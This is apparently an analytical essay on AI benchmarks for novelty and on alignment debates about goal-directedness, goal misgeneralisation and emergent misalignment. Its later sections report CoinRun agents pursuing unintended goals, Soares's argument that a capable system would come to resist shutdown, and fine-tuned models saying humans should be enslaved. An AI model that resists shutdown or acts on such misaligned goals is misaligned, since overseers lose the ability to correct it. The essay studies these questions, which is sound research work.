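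The software around a model, called a harness, can have an even larger effect. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) finds that harness design can achieve much of the performance on the first version without special training. It seems odd to call either of Opus 5's scores the model's intelligence when the same model can get both.

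This objection is right about what deserves credit for the scores, but it doesn't make them meaningless. Compressing a model to fit on a small computer gives it no information about the rules of a hidden game. The combined system still had to work those out, and that is the system people will use. The engineering does, however, obscure why the system succeeded. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives a good example. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, attracted attention because a very small network scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1. When ARC Prize removed parts of the system one by one, the hierarchical design it is named for made little difference compared with an ordinary network of similar size. Much of the performance came from a barely documented loop in which the model repeatedly refines its answer.

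*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* raises a deeper objection, that the format suits trial and error. A program can test thousands of candidate rules on the example pairs, without penalty, before it submits an answer. A doctor can't try a hundred treatments on the same patient before choosing one. The objection applies more to the grid puzzles than to the games, where every trial uses an action and lowers the score.

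### Transfer under controlled conditions

Researchers can't easily tell how new a task is to a model trained on much of the internet. Gangloff and Hůla avoided this problem in their experiment with Sudoku-like puzzles by making every puzzle their model was given. Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid in which every row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6, plus two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. One extra rule might require each number in the bottom row to be three more than the number above it in the top row, wrapping around from 6 to 1. The model trained on 500 combinations of rules. One version got no information about the rules, another got a symbolic description of them, and a third got two solved grids.

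| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Two solved grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combination of rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Familiar rules that had never occurred together | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| A rule, though each pair of its components had occurred together | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| A rule, with some components that had never occurred together | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

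The rules in the last two rows were all missing from training, yet accuracy with a description differs by 44 points between the rows. Having seen a rule before mattered less than having seen its parts in combination. Tasks absent from the training data can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and this is presumably also true for large language models.

Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the description did worse than no information in the hardest case because the model had come to depend on it. A model that always receives a correct description never has to infer rules from the grid, so it has no other way to find them when it can't interpret a description. They tested this by hiding the description in half of the training puzzles. Accuracy rose from 34.6% to 58.8% in the hardest case and fell by about two points on familiar rules. The model and the rules were the same, so a small change in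 training greatly affected how well the model handled novelty.

The model has only about a million parameters, and the researchers tested just one type of network, so the percentages don't directly measure how Claude or GPT would perform. The experiment does offer one explanation of why very broad training helps with new tasks, which is that more training text leaves fewer pairs of ideas that the model has never encountered together.

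### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems in mathematics can test AI systems on questions whose answers the developers can't have supplied, because nobody had them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof was found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

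In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge therefore chose the direction, at least at first, and the model went further than Alpöge could have gone alone. The computer check shows that the theorem is true, but not who had which idea. The proof is better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model would have done given only the problem.

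AI systems have produced many proofs, so their success is unlikely to be a fluke. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

djbinder found no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One might expect AI to favour counterexamples because a single exception refutes a claim about all whole numbers, and a fast computer can search for it by brute force, while a proof has to cover every case.

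Counts of successes leave out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a trial on a preselected list of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. That is about $10,000 per solution, which is cheap for a result worth a paper in a good journal. Extra attempts and more money produced further solutions, but 63 of the problems were still open when the study appeared. So in September 2026, a leading model working alone on a small budget could solve a few such problems but failed at most of them. Its successes are still remarkable, since mathematicians had failed to solve any of the 68.

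### Solving a problem and posing one

The solutions to these problems were new to everyone, but the problems were already well studied. The Riemann hypothesis came with a precise statement and a reliable way to recognise success, and someone looking for a new question or a useful new concept has neither.

The line between the two is not sharp, because people often have to invent concepts to solve hard problems. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group while working out which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written with roots, and groups are now important far beyond that question. An AI proof could contain a similarly useful concept. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports a test of four AI systems on ten research problems. On three of the problems, the systems sometimes produced arguments different from the human ones. The referees also complained that the systems wrote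 out routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the result they needed. Lean would not accept a proof with such gaps.

A proof can use a different argument without introducing a new concept. The practical test is whether other people can use an idea from the proof elsewhere, and this takes time, especially when the proof has 17 million lines. A 76,000-line version appeared within five days, which is still very long but gives mathematicians a better chance of finding out what the proof contains. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, so the method is not limited to one special case. For now, the results show that AI systems can make discoveries when people have stated the problem, but they are much weaker evidence that the systems can decide which problems are worth stating.

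### Paid work

AI agents have a less impressive record on ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

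The failures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the standard is professional work in many different trades, and hardly any single person could meet it in all of them. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is as striking a sign of progress as anything in the ARC-AGI results. But Astra, which scored about 21%, also scored 99.9% on the hidden games, so success at unfamiliar games is a poor predictor of success at paid work.

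In engineering, an AI system can satisfy the rules of an unfamiliar problem and still not solve it well enough. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed five of the 26 tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (2026). Astra produced a valid design for all 16 tasks that called for a new one, but only two of its designs met the performance targets.

Part of the explanation may be that games and formal proofs give quick, reliable feedback, whereas a freelancer often learns what the client wanted only after delivering the work. Another likely part is that people accumulate experience. A designer who has finished fifty projects applies what they learned to the next one, but a language model begins its fifty-first project with the same weights as its first unless its developers have retrained it.

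The ARC-AGI tests hardly measure learning that builds up over time. As *PotARCin* makes explicit, "skill acquisition" in these puzzles means working out a rule within one task. Developers partly make up for the missing memory by having agents keep notes, as Frieder did, but notes are an uncertain substitute for learning. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, notes helped agents improve greatly at chess, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got worse at NetHack as it gained experience.

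### Has AI reached human-level intelligence?

Published verdicts differ, and much of the difference comes from how they define intelligence. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, defines general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Under this definition, a system doesn't have to be perfect, do everything, or think as people do. No person can do everything either, so gaps in a system's abilities don't disqualify it.

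ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire *any* skill a human can, as *efficiently* as a human can". The post announcing GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score still describes the tests' purpose as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI.

The first definition concerns what a system can do, and the second concerns how it gains that ability. The case that AI systems meet the first definition has become stronger since the comment appeared. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis and completes two fifths of a varied set of professional projects has more breadth and depth than most people, even if it makes some mistakes that they wouldn't. Someone could still argue that such a system is too unreliable to count as generally intelligent, but they would then have to explain why unreliable people do.

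On the second definition, ARC-AGI-3 no longer provides much evidence of a gap, because GPT-6 Astra learned the games in fewer actions than the typical player. But the word "any" makes the definition very demanding, because a gap remains if people learn even one skill more efficiently. Lasting skills are the most obvious candidate. An apprentice who spends a month in a workshop gets better at the trade and stays better, while a model that has to consult its notes each morning may do the work well but hasn't acquired the skill in the same way. ARC Prize's verdict is therefore reasonable on its own definition, though the best support for it now comes from outside its tests.

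## Does the ability to handle novelty make a system pursue goals?

A system that wins an unfamiliar game in a few moves appears to be trying to win. Some researchers argue that it really is trying, because a system can't reliably get past unforeseen obstacles unless it is goal-directed, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome. If so, developers can't build an AI scientist without building something that pursues goals. The argument is persuasive for goals that last as long as a task. It gives much less reason to expect a system to keep pursuing an outcome after the task ends, or to pursue it by every available means.

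### The argument from hard tasks

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, set out the argument in detail. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its main steps are:

1. People will want AI systems to carry out very valuable projects, such as curing cancer. They can specify such a project only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps.
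2. These projects contain many obstacles that differ from one another and that nobody can predict.
3. A system can reliably get past unforeseen obstacles only if it chooses actions for their effect on the outcome.
4. A system that can carry out these projects is therefore approximately goal-directed.

Barnett and Gillen call a task "hard" if only a tiny share of possible action sequences succeeds and people have to specify it by its outcome. It must also take many different skills and require the system to do things it wasn't initially trained to do. The Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were hard by this definition. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers isn't, even though few people could do it in their heads.

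Someone following exact instructions for a cake only has to get each step right, while someone told only to produce a cake has to work out the steps. Nobody can write exact instructions for curing cancer, but people can say that a cure would remove all the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Developers might try to avoid this step by storing a response to every obstacle beforehand, but Barnett and Gillen argue that this would take far more computation than working out responses to the obstacles that actually appear. The stored responses would also fail when a new kind of obstacle came up.

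Nate Soares makes a similar argument in MIRI's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). In a comment quoted in the discussion of that post, Soares explains why nobody can plan a series of experiments completely in advance. Suppose a project needs 20 successive experiments, each with three possible results. A complete plan has to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results, while a scientist who responds to each result as it arrives has to think about only 20 results. Surprises make the complete plan even less practical, because a surprising result may call for new concepts, and the planner would have to develop them for billions of results that never occur.

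Barnett and Gillen also define goals about outcomes formally. Let a stand for a system's early actions, s for the later state of the world, and g for the goal. The goal is about outcomes if

I(a; g | s) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number and I is mutual information, which here measures how much the actions reveal about the goal to someone who already knows the later state. In other words, anyone who can see how things turned out learns almost nothing more about whether the system succeeded by finding out what it did. "There is a cake on the table" is a goal of this kind. "The cook was kind to the kitchen staff" is not, because the cake looks the same either way. Barnett and Gillen treat kindness as a constraint on behaviour, and they accept that a capable system may have constraints as well as goals.

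The word "approximately" in step 4 allows for imperfection. A walking robot may recover from a gentle push but not from a fall, so it pursues its goal only within limits. Barnett and Gillen claim that a system able to do hard tasks must handle a wide enough range of disturbances to complete them, not that it must plan perfectly.

### When an experiment fails

Suppose a laboratory tests a compound that should kill diseased cells in a dish, and the cells survive. A program that follows a fixed protocol counts the survivors, finds more than the protocol allows, repeats the test once, and then stops and alerts a technician. It has to store the current step, the result and a rule for what comes next, but it needs no information about the disease or the purpose of the test.

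A system told only to cure the disease has to work out what to do when the compound fails. The batch may be faulty, the compound may not get into the cells, or the cells may pump it out again. The protein the compound blocks may also have nothing to do with the disease. A fresh batch would fix the first problem, but if the protein is irrelevant, making one would be a waste of time, as would spending a year getting the compound into the cells.

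To choose well, the second system has to represent what would count as a cure and how killing these cells was supposed to contribute to one. It also has to estimate the result of each alternative. The protocol program needs none of this. But the example doesn't require the second system to represent its own survival or any outcome beyond the cure.

The developers could add a branch to the protocol for each of the four explanations. The program would then recover from this failure too, but only because its developers had foreseen it, much as Evans had worked out the method for ANALOGY. If the developers can foresee an obstacle, they can pursue the goal themselves and give the program only the resulting rule. Step 3 therefore applies only to obstacles that are new to both the developers and the system.

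### Learning during the project

Barnett and Gillen add that a system doing novel science has to keep learning. It can't start with all the facts it needs, because nobody has discovered some of them yet. It may also need skills that don't exist yet. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate the answers to difficult calculations.

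Discoveries also depend on earlier ones. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve cells carry electrical signals by putting electrodes inside them. They could do this only because someone had noticed that certain squid have extremely large nerve fibres. Nobody could have listed the skills the experiment required before learning about the squid.

A person could decide what the system should learn next, but would have to understand the problem and the gaps in the system's knowledge. Barnett and Gillen think this would slow research to roughly human speed. If the person approves whatever the system proposes to learn, the system is in effect directing its own learning.

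This part of the argument shows that the project needs learning, but not that one system has to do all of it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) treats learning and competence as separable. One AI service can develop and train another, which then does its job without changing further. A language model with fixed weights can also use notes to record what a project has discovered, though notes have so far been an uneven substitute for learning. Either arrangement makes it easier for people to inspect what has changed. But if a development service chooses by itself which abilities a project needs, Barnett and Gillen's point about self-directed learning applies to the two services together.

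### Systems built for one task and systems built for new ones

Some capable systems may never need to handle unforeseen obstacles. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes two approaches to building AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately, as engineers design a different appliance for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, they build systems that use experience of other tasks to understand new ones with little task-specific training.

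Richard Ngo expects the task-based approach to work well where developers can collect or generate plenty of data, as in chess, where a program can play millions of games against itself. But there are few chief executives to learn from, and a realistic simulation of a company, its staff and its markets would be extremely hard to build, so he expects generalisation-based systems to be the first to overtake people in such jobs.

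In an interview for Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo said that a system working in one narrow field can memorise rules of thumb, but one that has to cope with long projects, many environments or little data needs something more, which lets it "get more out of less". Barnett and Gillen think stored responses fail under these same conditions. If both arguments are right, the systems used for jobs with the least training data will be the ones most likely to be goal-directed.

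Ngo is less sure than Barnett and Gillen that general ability leads to goals. Ngo describes goal-directed agency as a set of abilities that training has to develop and that high intelligence alone doesn't produce. A language model might learn to answer questions that no person can and still have no goals of its own. Ngo compares this to the human visual system, which is very useful without being particularly goal-directed. Perhaps understanding the world and changing it seem closely linked to people because their ancestors survived by doing both.

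Yudkowsky and Soares's example of human versatility is the best-known precedent for the opposite view. Humans, whose distant ancestors made spears, went on to pursue goals those ancestors could not have had, such as reaching the Moon. This shows that versatility can greatly extend what a creature tries to achieve, but it is weak evidence that versatility creates goals, because animals sought food and avoided predators long before any of them were versatile enough to design an aircraft.

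### Do valuable tasks have to be hard?

Barnett and Gillen acknowledge that their definition excludes much valuable work. They think an AI system that writes fairly simple code can easily be both safe and useful. Their argument concerns systems that can greatly speed up research, so it doesn't cover an AI industry that sells only translation, bookkeeping and routine programming. But companies would give up a great deal by limiting themselves to such products, and no leading company has shown any sign of doing so.

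People also rarely specify a project by its outcome alone. A hospital that wants a new treatment also wants the researchers to get patients' consent and report their data honestly. Barnett and Gillen reply that simple rules are easy to get around. Someone forbidden to make false statements can still mislead people with carefully chosen true ones. A better rule would forbid leaving people with false beliefs, but that rule is about an outcome. This reply works well for dishonesty, where the harm lies in the effect, but less well for a rule such as "stop when a supervisor tells you to", which is about an action and is fairly easy to check.

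### Weak and strong goals

Katja Grace (2022) objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that "goal-directed" covers very different kinds of system. A thermostat brings a room to a certain temperature. A better one might also open the windows. At the extreme, a system would take every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, even funding research and building a mining empire. This last system is close to a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best serves a single consistent set of preferences. Utility maximisers are dangerous with almost any goal, because they could find some use for nearly everything in the world.

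Grace suggests that many useful systems will remain only weakly goal-directed. A household robot might run on a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably, but we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ways of doing so. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

The robot doesn't refute step 3, because a hard task requires a system to pursue its outcome reliably in novel circumstances, and Grace says a system like the robot shouldn't be expected to do that. If nobody knows how to cure a disease, a system that cures it must have found a new way to do so. Grace's objection is stronger against any argument from step 4 to a utility maximiser, because a system can find new ways to cure a disease and still ignore most of the opportunities that a utility maximiser would take.

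Ngo's six traits of agency help show how much the argument establishes. The second column gives what a hard task seems to require of each trait.

| Trait | What a hard task requires |
|---|---|
| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of actions |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by their expected outcomes |
| Flexibility | Changing the plan when a step fails |
| Self-awareness | Recognising which facts and skills are missing |
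| Coherence | Working towards the same outcome until the project ends |
| Scale | Taking account of effects as far ahead as the project's outcome |

Planning, consequentialism and flexibility follow almost directly from the failed experiment, but the task requires only limited forms of the other three. A system can notice that it knows no organic chemistry without having any preference about its own future, and it can plan five years ahead for a five-year project without giving any weight to the sixth year.

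Some critics reject talk of AI wants altogether. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, questions Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for reasoning about advanced AI as though it had desires. But Barnett and Gillen's argument doesn't depend on AI having anything like human desire. Opponents of a chess program do well to assume that it will defend its queen, even though it feels nothing about the piece.

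### Services without a single agent

Drexler accepts that AI will become superhumanly capable across almost every field, but denies that this requires an agent with lasting goals. In his model, general intelligence consists of many AI services, including some that develop new ones. In a project to find a cure, one system might propose molecules, another might predict side effects and a third might criticise the plans, while people chose between the options. No single system would need to represent the cure as its own goal.

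Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services rather than as one independent agent. In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler looks back on two years of articles and describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", which people can steer through structured workflows.

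Barnett and Gillen's argument still applies to Drexler's arrangement as a whole. If the project keeps recovering from unforeseen failures, something in it must be comparing alternatives by their effect on the cure. People can make these comparisons, and they already have goals, so the AI systems don't need lasting goals. The arrangement depends on people being able to keep that role without making the project too slow.

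How much people slow the project depends on how much of the work they keep. If their decisions take one hour for every ten hours that the project used to take, even infinitely fast AI can speed it up only tenfold. Barnett and Gillen count a system as "doing" science if it replaces researchers or at least speeds them up dramatically. Their benchmark is a factor of 30, at which the AI does about 97% of the work and people have two minutes for every hour the project used to take. In that time, they could approve major decisions but couldn't check every experiment.

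Grace thinks the advantage of agents over people with good tools may be small for large, important tasks. Taking out a calculator is a nuisance when buying groceries but hardly matters when buying a house, and advanced science may be more like buying a house. The comparison is plausible for projects with a few big decisions, but less so for those with thousands of small ones, like most laboratory research. Competing companies would also have a reason to hand more decisions to agents, even if the gain were modest.

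### Goals that end with the task

A system may be strongly goal-directed during a task and have no goal afterwards. Drexler argues that practical tasks are naturally limited in scope and duration. A translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, however intelligent it becomes, so it would waste any effort it spent gaining resources for later. Grace makes a similar point about a person in a timed chess game, who has no reason to use that time to earn money for better chess lessons.

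A narrow subject doesn't guarantee a limited task, however. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's remark that someone who wanted to play the best possible game of chess could use all the world's resources to build chess-playing machinery. The task in Grace's example is limited because the game is played on a clock, not because it is only chess. "Cure this disease" has no time limit, and such a project might take ten years, during which more money and equipment would help and a shutdown would prevent success. People can set a budget and a deadline, but the system then has to treat them as limits and not as further obstacles to overcome.

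Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related objection in the discussion of Soares's post. Soares says that a system wants something, in a behavioural sense, if it keeps steering back towards a target despite obstacles. Christiano pointed out that a language model asked to achieve X may behave this way, but will pursue Y instead if asked to, so its users can control what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't easily change or test for. Christiano accused Soares of switching from the first meaning of "want" to the second.

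Another participant replied that even if Soares was right that success at long tasks goes with wanting things, people would still have to find out, as a separate question, how visible and controllable those wants were. This seems the best way to settle the exchange, though it leaves Soares with a smaller claim than the one Christiano attacked.

Christiano's side also proposed asking the system for one good action at a time. In one version, a system works on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how promising it looks. This training might produce a system that aims only at good ratings for the next hour. Soares had anticipated the proposal in an earlier comment, arguing that people who carry out suggested actions they can't understand are relying on the system's judgement just as much as if it acted alone. One-step advice is therefore safer only if the person rating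 it can tell good steps from bad ones, which is harder the more novel the work is.

### Hard tasks in 2026

Barnett and Gillen wrote that the systems of 2024 did not seem dangerously capable or goal-directed. They thought GPT-4 could look goal-directed on familiar tasks but often stopped doing so when it met a novel obstacle. AI systems have since done work of a kind they listed as hard. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by Alpöge and Claude. As with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people could specify it only by its outcome, and nobody knew beforehand what obstacles would arise.

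By one crude measure, AI may even have passed the 30-fold benchmark in mathematics. djbinder's count implies that the most-discussed open problems were resolved more than 60 times as fast during the recent wave of AI results as from 1992 to 2025. Companies deliberately targeted famous problems and spent heavily on them, so this doesn't mean that AI now does 97% of mathematical research. But it is no longer safe to assume that the argument concerns only systems of the distant future.

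The record supports the first two steps. People gave AI systems tasks they could specify only by outcome, and did so as soon as the systems had a reasonable chance of success. The proofs provide less evidence about step 3 because people often guided the work. Alpöge steered the approach to the Riemann hypothesis for much of the way, so some of the responses to unforeseen obstacles came from Alpöge rather than from AI.

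The ARC-AGI-3 games are better evidence for step 3. GPT-6 Astra mastered them without guidance, even though neither the model nor its developers had seen them before, and a store of fixed responses could hardly have done this. So at least while it plays, the model chooses actions for their expected effect on the outcome.

We can learn little about lasting goals from the games or the proofs. When a game ends, the model moves on to another with a different aim, as Drexler and Christiano would expect. But Barnett and Gillen had in mind projects lasting several years and involving many people, experiments, budgets and irreversible decisions. Mathematics is unusually well suited to limited tasks and human control, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it line by line. Success there is weak evidence that a ten-year medical project would go the same way. Whether a system's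 goals would be the ones its developers intended is a separate question.

It is also unclear what result would count against the argument. In the 2023 discussion, one participant asked Soares to name a task that AI systems wouldn't manage before they wanted things. The participant expected an answer like going to the Moon, and predicted that Soares would still be making the same argument after AI had sped up research tenfold. The complaint is fair, because Soares describes the point as almost tautological. If wanting an outcome just means steering towards it past obstacles, then every success at a hard task confirms the claim by definition, and we can't use the claim to tell which successful systems are dangerous.

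*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it merely appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores and stabilises one. One such test for long projects would be to cancel a project halfway through and give the system an unrelated task with the same tools and notes. If its actions still favoured the cancelled project, it would have a goal that had outlasted its task. If they didn't, that would be some evidence for Drexler's view, provided the system couldn't tell it was being tested.

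## Do a system's goals carry over to new situations?

A system can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal its trainers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have produced it repeatedly in agents that play small video games. The evidence on language models is more mixed. Training a model to behave badly in one narrow field can make it behave badly in others, but good behaviour learned in one field can also spread.

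### Goals that look the same in training

Developers judge a system's goals mainly by what it does in training and tests. But people value a system that handles novelty because they can use it in situations that training and tests didn't cover. Two different goals may produce the same behaviour in every situation the developers have checked but different behaviour in others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity".

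Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients. In its new home, a vase stands in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or unimportant. The robot's training is consistent with all three, and more practice on the original surface wouldn't help. Someone who has seen two bits of a three-bit sequence and must guess the third has the same problem. In both cases the data don't determine the answer, so the guess depends on the learner's priors.

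The reward may be correct in such cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which people give a system a poor substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on AI systems' answers made the systems better at convincing people that the answers were right, but not at answering correctly. Improving the reward might solve that problem, but the coffee robot would still learn nothing about vases.

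### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration used a far simpler system than today's models. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. Every level had a different layout, so the agent couldn't memorise a series of moves, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

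The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, slightly more than the 55.50% a simple baseline agent managed. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

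Langosco and colleagues also wanted a way to tell a wrong goal from plain incompetence. They compare two explanations of the path, τ, that an agent takes. Either it was pursuing some goal R, or it was following some fixed rule d without a goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over the possible goals R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over the possible rules d,

where η is the probability given to each goal or rule beforehand. If the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agent is on average higher than p_device, its goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 99.99% that an agent which kept walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the figure was about 7%. The calculation is impractical in large environments, where researchers have to guess the goal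 from the behaviour.

In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether this was a mistake depends on which the developers wanted. A third agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent learned to pursue them as if collecting them were the goal. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all of them, although half were useless.

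These failures were easy to reduce. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that if the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of a level during training, the agent would later find it anywhere in a level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates part of the choice of training situations by concentrating on those in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In these situations, the intended goal and its substitute often require different actions.

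All these remedies require a training environment in which the coin can move, so somebody has to think of moving it. They work well for situations that are new to the system but not to its developers. If the developers haven't foreseen the difference that matters, they don't know what to vary in training.

### Why skills might carry over further than goals

Soares argued in 2022 that this is a central problem for advanced AI because a system's abilities generalise further than its alignment, meaning the match between its goals and those its developers intended. Yudkowsky makes the same argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. If a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, and training corrects whatever produced them. But if its goal fits the reward in every training case and differs only in other situations, training has no errors to correct.

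Soares adds that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so capable systems should end up with similar skills. What they use those skills for remains "a free parameter". The main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced hunger and sexual desire because these led to more descendants at the time. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares expects something similar of an AI system that has learned in simple environments to let its operators shut it down. As its skills spread to new fields, it would work out that being shut down prevents it from achieving its goals, and its training would no longer make it accept shutdown.

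The argument is right that a system's beliefs are tested against the world wherever it goes, while only people test whether its goals are the intended ones. But people do run those tests, whereas nobody was overseeing natural selection to notice that humans were using condoms and adjust the training. Soares accepts that human foresight gives developers an advantage over evolution, but doubts that current methods use it enough. The CoinRun results show that a small adjustment can achieve a lot when developers know what to adjust.

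### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Recognising a good outcome is usually easier than bringing one about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they are good at getting it. Language models learn about human values from ordinary text because people constantly discuss those values. The reward model, which scores a system's behaviour during training, is often a small addition to a much larger network, which suggests that scoring is the easier job. A reward model can also treat anything uncertain as bad, while a system that has to act can't avoid uncertainty so easily.

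CoinRun offers a direct test of whether judging generalises better than acting, and it did not. The agent had an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated how promising each situation was. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level and that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The two parts had also learned different things. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic still rated the spot just before the wall most highly, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

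The CoinRun result counts against Millidge's general claim, but not much against the claim about language models. The CoinRun agent was trained only on CoinRun, so it had no concept of a coin as something people want. A language model has read about coins and vases, and about how owners react when someone breaks their things.

A harder problem for Millidge is that a system can understand a value without acting on it. Soares illustrates this in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* with a system that makes people happy during training. It might have the wrong concept of happiness, and later lock people in cells and drug them. Or it might never have aimed at happiness, only at a mixture of other things that happened to produce kind behaviour. Better understanding could correct the wrong concept, but it wouldn't give the system a goal it never had. Millidge partly concedes the point, saying he doesn't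 fully understand how training instils values in an agent. He also warns that a powerful system trained against a weaker reward model may find outcomes that score well but are bad.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early, harmless case involving Gopher, a language model that had learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions by first asking for the values of unknown variables. When tested on an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a needless question. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question whether or not it needed the answer.

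Later results are more worrying. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, further trained models on one narrow task, writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed, for example, that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they have also caused it with harmful advice, examples of gaming a reward, and even unpopular tastes in art and design.

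Here the researchers deliberately trained bad behaviour, unlike in CoinRun, where the agent did what its trainers wanted until the coin moved. The surprise was how far the bad behaviour spread. One explanation is that a language model can imitate many kinds of character, and the easiest way for it to learn to write insecure code is to imitate the kind of character who would write it. The model would then act as that character on other subjects too.

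Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 openly available models, both very large. The models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so in most cases the researchers could prevent misalignment by stopping training early, while keeping over 90% of the task performance. But size doesn't reliably predict misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the mid-sized Llama-3.3-70B went from no misaligned answers to 40.7% after training on risky financial data.

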